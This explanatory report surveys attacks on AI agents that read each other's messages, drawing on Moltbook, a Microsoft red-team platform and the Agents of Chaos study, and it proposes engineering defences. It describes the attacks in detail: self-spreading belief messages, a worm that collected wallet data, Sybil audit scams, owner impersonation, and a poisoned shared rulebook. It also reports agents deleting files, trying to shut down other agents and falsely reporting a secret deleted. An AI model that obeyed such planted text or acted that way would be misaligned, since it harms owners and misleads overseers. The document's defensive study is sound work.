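*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market for AI buyers and sellers, which is closer to the bookseller's case. Sellers faked endorsements and signs of popularity to attract buying agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while the small models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more money to the manipulators. An operator who chooses a small model to save money may therefore get one that is easier to fool.

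Another remedy is to weigh opinions by principal, so that one person's three agents count once. The harness would merge their recommendations before passing them to the model. Where the library can't tell who is behind the accounts, it could treat all newcomers' recommendations on one question as a single opinion, though honest newcomers' opinions would then count for less. Soffer and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well merging would work, because its participants all appeared separately.

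Ordinary software should do this weighing, because models do it badly. According to *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models make poor use of another agent's record and respond to superficial cues in the current conversation. They also follow other agents' opinions even when these contradict what the model already knows.

### Messages that agents pass on

A message can spread if it gives each agent that reads it a reason to repeat it. It may include an open request to be repeated, or it may be framed as a good cause or an urgent warning. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mind viruses" for ideas that lead agents to pass them on after adopting them.

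Whether such a message keeps spreading depends on the chance *p* that an agent adopts the idea after one contact, and the number *k* of other agents that each adopter reaches. Each adopter produces *pk* new ones on average, so the idea spreads if *k* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is 5%, each adopter has to reach more than 20 others, which would take many private conversations but could take only one post in a busy public thread.

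*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which self-copying prompts spread faster when all the agents shared one message history than when each saw only some of the messages. The spread followed a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as fewer unaffected agents remain.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they told one of six agents working on a shared coding project to spread a belief. They counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end. A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

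The infected agents often stopped their coding work, but few did anything dangerous. In the supremacy experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, agents sent a command to the surrounding computer system in only one of 20 trials.

The other experiment is more like a meeting between strangers' agents. Two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their conversation, and an agent that had just picked up an idea from the exchange then met another that had not seen it. Only what the agents had written in their files carried over to the next meeting. Some ideas lasted through ten meetings, but their content often changed. A call for AI rights, for example, became a vague promise that each mind would take the next one seriously.

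This drift would make it harder for the bookseller to spread his shop's name. The messages that survived best included a request for exact copying. Ordinary software can detect such copying by looking for long passages that several visitors repeat. The software would also flag visitors who quote each other for good reasons, so a match should lead to a review rather than a ban.

The pairs talked in private, and the first agent in each chain had only one goal, to spread the idea. Agents with no task of their own were also easier to infect, whereas most visitors to the library's thread come with a question. An idea posted in a public thread may therefore reach more agents, but each may be harder to convince.

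Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the easiest remedy, a short warning about such ideas in an agent's standing instructions, had the strongest effect and made the agent almost immune. The warning might not hold if attackers rewrote their messages to overcome it, as they did with other defences that rely on instructions. The library also can't add the warning to its visitors' agents. It can only keep its own agent from repeating the message, which matters because every visitor reads that agent's replies.

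Di Maio (2026) proposes that agents check a source before they forward its content, or at least mark the content as unverified. The proposal appears in *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures*, a draft for discussion in community groups of the web standards body W3C. The draft reports no tests. According to the survey, marking where each message came from can greatly reduce the spread of self-copying prompts, but only in combination with other defences.

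### People who see only the answer

If the bookseller succeeds and the library's agent recommends his shop, someone who reads the whole thread might notice how his agents brought this about. But people who follow a link to the answer, or read an assistant's summary of it, would learn only that the library recommends the shop. They would probably trust the recommendation more than an advertisement because it carries the library's name.

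Tran makes the same point about influence campaigns. An operator doesn't have to persuade people directly if he can manipulate the agent they rely on. Tran cites work by Microsoft researchers on attempts to make AI assistants keep recommending a particular company.

It's harder to say how far a manipulated answer would change people's minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes 255 experimental conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade a person over four turns. A reader of the library's thread isn't talking to the bookseller, so the bookseller can't answer that reader's objections. But the reader also has no reason to expect persuasion, so may be less careful. Experiments on direct conversations don't show which effect is larger.

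Some designers want every AI participant to carry a visible label. XMTP's *Guidelines For Agents*, written for group chats on a messaging network, require agents to identify themselves "both visually and programmatically", so that both people and software can recognise them. Di Maio proposes that an agent also say it isn't human at the start of each session. Neither document tests whether labels make readers more careful.

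A label identifies what kind of participant wrote a post, but not what influenced it. The library's agent could be correctly labelled and still repeat the bookseller's claim. Readers would benefit more from seeing the source of each part of an answer, for example that the number of copies came from the catalogue and the name of the shop came from a visitor. The harness can record sources as it assembles the model's input, although a model given both sources may mix them in one sentence.

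Labels also affect the agents that read them. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the models adopted wrong answers more often from participants labelled as AI than from unlabelled ones. The library could show the AI labels to people but give its own agent neutral names for the same participants, such as "visitor 4".

If the staff deleted a manipulated answer, earlier readers would still be misinformed. A correction in the same place would at least reach the people and agents that return to the thread.

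### Letting visitors change the agent's mind but not its permissions

The library's agent should be open to persuasion, because visitors may know that the catalogue lists the wrong edition or that a recommended shop has closed. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* notes that persuasion can help agents correct false assumptions and reach better decisions. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, pressure from employees led some obedient purchasing assistants to break the rule, but it also led some disobedient ones to follow it again. Training a model to ignore pressure might prevent these corrections as well as the violations.

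Designers can avoid some of this conflict by separating what the agent believes from what it may do. Visitors can influence the model's views, while ordinary software holds the permissions and takes no part in the argument. For the library, the division might look like this:

| What a visitor convinces the agent of | What the agent may do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue lists the wrong edition | Check again and mention the reported error | Change the catalogue |
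| The reading group's request is urgent | Mark the request as urgent for the staff | Send an email without review |
| The visitor works for the library | Explain how staff log in | Give the visitor staff access |
| A bookshop has three copies | Report this as a visitor's claim | Recommend the shop in the library's name |

The purchasing assistants had no such division. Their rule was part of the text the model weighed against the price and the manager's wishes, so a good enough argument could outweigh it. If the company's software had rejected every uncertified supplier, the same arguments might have changed the assistant's recommendation but not the purchase.

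The permissions also need protection. Di Maio proposes storing an agent's limits where the agent can't write to them. Any change would need the owner's confirmation through a channel that the agent can neither use nor imitate. If a visitor convinced the library's agent that its limits were too strict, the agent could tell a librarian, but the limits would stay in place until the librarian changed them.

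The division is least clear when the reply itself is harmful, since software can't reliably recognise every sentence that favours one bookshop. The library could let the agent name only shops on a list kept by the staff. This would stop the bookseller, but it would also prevent an honest visitor from telling the agent about a new shop. The restriction may be worth that loss where a false answer would cost people money.

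## What happened on platforms open to agents

In early 2026, agents with different owners began to read and answer each other in large numbers. Researchers have examined in detail three places where this happened: the social network Moltbook, an internal platform at Microsoft, and a pair of chat servers run by university researchers. None is quite like the thread in our imaginary library. On Moltbook and Microsoft's platform, agents mostly talk to each other, not to an agent that belongs to the host. The university study comes closest, because strangers wrote to agents that worked for somebody else.

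### How agents joined Moltbook and why they kept returning

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. It opened on 28 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, an owner gives an agent a sign-up link and the agent registers itself. The site then recognises the agent by its API key, a secret string that works like a password. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) says that linking the account to a human operator was optional. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that the site promoted one agent per person but verified nothing.

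Moltbook was built around OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and messaging apps. OpenClaw has a timer called the *heartbeat*, which starts the model every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. Moltbook instructed each agent that joined to add the site to that schedule. At every heartbeat, the agent fetched fresh instructions from Moltbook's server, read new posts and sometimes followed links, with nobody reviewing any of it.

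Each owner was therefore trusting strangers, both the other members who wrote the posts and whoever controlled the server that supplied the instructions. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that security researchers saw the "lethal trifecta" in this arrangement.

The timer also leaves moderators very little time to remove a hostile post. If agents check in every 30 minutes and their timers are evenly spread, a post that stays up for ten minutes reaches about a third of the agents that follow that part of the site, and one that stays up for half an hour reaches all of them. Holding newcomers' posts for review before publication avoids this problem but slows the conversation.

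Moltbook relied on votes, which gave each account a score, and on a bot called Clawd Clawderberg, which welcomed members, removed spam and banned offenders, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. The bot was the closest thing the site had to a hosted agent, and it had to read the same untrusted posts as its members.

### An open database and 88 accounts per owner

Three days after the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that publishing such a key is normal with the database service Moltbook used, provided rules limit which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's data.

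The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to unrelated services such as OpenAI's. Anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. Even without a token, anyone could edit existing posts, and Wiz's researchers changed one to prove it. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post for agents to read at their next heartbeat.

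Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz reported the first. The first repair protected the tokens but left the posts open to editing for about another hour. The site also replaced all the keys, according to TechRadar. Wiz describes what an outsider could have done but reports no case of a criminal doing it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so other people may have found it too.

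Rules in the database would have prevented all of this. Signed requests would have prevented part of it, because the site would have stored only public keys, but they wouldn't have stopped an intruder from editing posts directly in the database.

Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, and Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. If the count included all of those, the other owners had about 59 accounts each, still far too many for a per-account limit such as a token bucket to restrain an owner.

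Most accounts registered on Moltbook did little. The site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents by its sale in March. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts, about twice as many as the site had at the time of the sale, and found around 185,000 active agents, or about one for every 15 registrations. An operator who uses registrations to measure interest, or support for an opinion, could overestimate it by a factor of 15 even without an attack.

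The active accounts were not always acting on their own, either. Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the heartbeat to look for human involvement, because an agent left alone posts at regular intervals and an owner's prompts disturb that rhythm. By this measure, people were behind most of the stories that made the site famous, in which agents seemed to become conscious, start religions or turn against humanity. The method would presumably miss a person who scheduled posts at regular intervals.

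### A thousand machines that opened a stranger's link

To test what a post could make its readers do, Zenity's research team published posts on Moltbook with links to a website it controlled, using only functions that Moltbook offered to everyone. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that over 1,000 separate endpoints (machines running agents) in more than 70 countries contacted the site in under a week. The Decoder reports more than 1,600 visits in total. Zenity's overview gives lower figures, over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, which may come from an earlier count.

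Some agents also rewrote the posts and published their own versions, which spread the link further without more work by the researchers. The voting system gave little protection. Zenity Labs saw posts stay at the top of the "Hot" list for more than two weeks, and estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 votes in a short time to reach it, which is hardly possible without coordinated accounts.

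The result shows that text on a public page caused real machines to act while their owners weren't watching. It shows less about what else those machines would have done, because the visit was harmless and many owners are happy for their agents to open links. Zenity argues that an attacker could have embedded far worse instructions. It had shown in earlier work that an injection could take over a computer running OpenClaw, but it did not combine that attack with the Moltbook posts. Zenity's overview also doesn't include the number of agents that read the posts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

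The owners could have prevented the visits with an allow-list of sites, or limited the damage by running the agent on a machine without private files. Moltbook could have removed links from new accounts' posts. The library should do the same, because its visitors' agents may also return on a schedule, and a hostile link in its thread would reach them under the library's name.

### How much of the content was hostile

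Several research groups collected Moltbook's posts and sorted them with automatic classifiers. Three of these studies are *When Agents Talk* (2026), *Behind the Prompt* (2026) and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Over 3,000 malicious posts, or about 1.3% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 posts from the first 12 days | 12.8% contained adversarial content |
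| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days | 28.7% touched on safety-related themes |

The figures differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because they measure different things. The 1.3% covers scams, injections, phishing and code that might be malicious. The 28.7% is the share of content on a theme, so it could include an agent's warning about scams. The samples also differ. *Behind the Prompt* covers about half of the posts from its period, and a third of those it collected were exact duplicates, so one persistent spammer can change the percentages a lot.

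The types of attack are more useful to an operator than the total number. Zhang and colleagues classed 31.9% of the attacks as social engineering, in which the attacker persuades or deceives the target, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands would have missed most of the attacks. Hostile posts also drew about six times as much engagement as ordinary ones, so a site that ranks posts by engagement may be promoting them.

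All of these numbers count attempts. The best evidence of actual loss is in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), which reports that agents had published API keys, passwords and the seed phrases of cryptocurrency wallets on pages that search engines index. Anyone who has a seed phrase can empty the wallet. The paper's summary doesn't establish whether the secrets were genuine or whether anyone used them, and Brach and colleagues judge the site to be closer to a harmless flood of poor text than to a disaster. On a smaller scale, researchers at the security company Tenable posted friendly questions about members' owners, and some agents replied with their owners' names.

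Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division. Wiz's findings predate the sale, and the published descriptions of how agents joined come from the site's first weeks, so neither shows how Meta admits agents now.

### Microsoft's platform, where agents had limits

Moltbook had so few controls that its failures provide little evidence of how well controls work. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a platform that had some. More than 100 agents, using models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family, each worked for a person and ran every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and send money. Agents voted on each other's posts, and those with low scores lost access to some of their tools. The platform also capped tool use and made agents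 wait 30 minutes between posts.

The researchers then attacked the platform in four ways. In one attack, they sent one agent a single message, presented as a game, with instructions to hand over private data from its owner's wallet and pass the game on. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next target itself. The message circulated for over 12 minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. A later Microsoft post describes such messages as spreading through more than 100 agents, but the original account reports six.

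The 30-minute delay didn't stop the message because the delay applied to forum posts and the message was sent privately. The chain ended when agents reached their action limits, but by then all six had given up their data. A limit on how often a message could be passed on would have helped more. Better still, the software could have blocked the release of wallet data to anyone but the owner.

In a second attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. Forty-two agents wrote 299 comments, and some of them invented evidence. The only agent reported to have objected called the thread a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes, even though the reputation system was meant to restrain bad behaviour.

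The agent that made the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, which would have taken more than two days at one every half hour. Microsoft Research doesn't say how long the discussion lasted, so either it went on for days or the half-hour delay didn't apply to comments. An operator who copies the rule should decide whether it covers comments, since a limit on new posts alone wouldn't slow an argument under an existing post.

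The third was a small Sybil attack, in which three accounts with official-sounding names contacted the same agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. The attacker needed only ordinary registration to create the accounts. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and sent back summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one pointed out that several accounts vouching for each other did not prove their authority.

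These victims tried to verify the claim, but they used contacts that the attacker had supplied, as people do when they call the phone number printed in a fraudulent letter. A list of genuine auditors, kept by the operator where visitors couldn't change it, would have shown whether the claim was true without relying on the model's judgement.

The last attack used an innocent agent as a go-between. The researchers told it to help another agent settle in and report back. It wrote its own friendly questions and, over five messages, collected the medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact of the other agent's owner. The target agent saw polite messages from the go-between and no trace of the attacker. Only a log of who had sent what to whom could have connected the attacker to the target.

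One agent's privacy manifesto became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. But a warning about suspicious behaviour also spread the false accusation, through the same forum and voting system. The agents had no reliable way to tell a useful warning from a malicious one.

Microsoft Research gives no success rates for most of these attacks. It proposes remedies, including limits on forwarding, checks that sources are independent, and records of where information came from, but did not test them. The platform was closed and the attackers were Microsoft's own testers, so the exercise shows what can happen among agents with these models and tools, but not how often it happens to the public.

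### Agents of Chaos: strangers and an obliging assistant

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that were always available to people other than their owners. The team used OpenClaw to set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, storage and access to Discord, a chat service where they interacted with their owners, other researchers and each other. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

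Anyone on the chat server or with an agent's email address could write to it, with hardly any admission step. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own standing instructions, where a line of text was the only statement of who was in charge. The study therefore shows what happens when the model's judgement is almost the only protection. An operator would be unwise to give a public agent this much freedom.

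Agents gave private information to strangers who asked for it. One researcher pressed an agent with a complaint and an invented deadline, then asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent 124 records and later the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a researcher's direct request for a social security number, but when asked to forward the email that contained it, the agent sent the whole email, which also included a bank account number. The personal details in that test were fictional.

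Attempts that looked like attacks were less successful. One agent refused instructions hidden in encoded text or written inside an image, as well as more than a dozen variations on fake administrator commands. The model seems to have recognised the usual form of an injection, but it did not treat requests that resembled office work with the same caution. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that persuasion was far more common than injection among the attacks on Moltbook.

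In the most serious failure, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing his display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent noticed that his account's permanent ID was different and refused him. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access. The permanent ID was still available to the software, but the agent didn't check it in the new channel.

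A slower attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added rules disguised as special holidays. The agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Comparing the document's digest with that of the approved version would have revealed the edits, as it does with a discovery card. Keeping the agent's rules where no visitor can write them would have been safer.

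Some failures were mundane. About ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments disabled a mail server. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. One of them set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. An earlier loop frightened an owner into taking down one of his agents, but a person turned out to have been prodding the agents every few messages.

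The agents' own reports were also unreliable. One agent promised to keep a stranger's secret, then wiped its mail setup to delete the email that contained it. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the owner's mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. Operators should therefore check the result of an important action in the system where it happened rather than rely on the agent's report.

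Shapira and colleagues set out to find ways that agents set up like this can fail, and did not estimate how often each failure occurs. They report five failed attacks but did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one found the method that worked. A few of the successful attacks had effects outside the experiment's files. In one, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, and the agent emailed a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

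### Ordinary security failures and failures of language models

Shapira and colleagues separate *contingent* failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from *fundamental* ones, which come from how language models work. They consider the false owner and constitution cases partly fundamental, because both exploited the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

This seems too pessimistic in the case of the false owner. The model can't authenticate anyone, but ordinary software could have compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's before allowing any file to be deleted. The impostor then couldn't have deleted anything, even after completely convincing the model. A useful test is whether a check that ignores the wording of the message would have stopped the harm.

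| What went wrong | Where | A check that ignores the wording | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone could read and change the database | Moltbook | Access rules in the database | Nothing |
| One person could register thousands of accounts | Moltbook | A cap or charge on registrations | People with the money or patience for many accounts |
| A display name passed for the owner | *Agents of Chaos* | Comparing the permanent ID | Theft of the owner's account |
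| Large attachments disabled the mail server | *Agents of Chaos* | A storage quota for each sender | Attackers with many addresses |
| Agents opened a stranger's link | Moltbook | An allow-list of sites | Hostile text on approved sites |
| A message spread and collected private data | Microsoft | Blocking the release of wallet data | The spread of the message itself |
| An agent forwarded an email with private details | *Agents of Chaos* | No access to the mailbox for strangers | Anything the agent may share with strangers |
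| Agents joined in a false accusation | Microsoft | None | Nearly all of it |

The failures in the first four rows would be familiar to any web developer and have long-established remedies. They include the largest exposure in the three cases, in which anyone could get 1.5 million agents' tokens from Moltbook's database without having to fool a language model. An operator who is short of time should fix these failures first.

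In the next three rows, a model did what a stranger wanted. The checks limit what the stranger can gain but don't make the model harder to persuade. Each check also removes something useful. For example, an agent that can't open the mailbox for strangers can't help a colleague who has a good reason to ask.

The evidence varies in strength. Wiz, Zenity and Tenable sell security products, so all three had a commercial reason to publish alarming results about a famous website. Wiz's central finding is still solid, because Moltbook fixed the fault and a second researcher had also found it. Zenity's count comes from its own server's records, and it warns of worse attacks than it tested. The academic researchers have no product to sell, but their classifiers differ widely in what they label hostile. The attacks by Microsoft and by Shapira and colleagues worked, but on agents that the researchers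 had access to and had often configured themselves.

The false accusation is the hardest failure to prevent because every agent was allowed to comment and vote, and the harm lay in what they wrote. The platform could have slowed it by counting comments as well as posts, or by holding any accusation against a named participant until a person had reviewed it. In the library's thread, holding accusations for review would also cover a visitor's claim that a particular bookshop cheats its customers, and a librarian would then have to check whether it was true.
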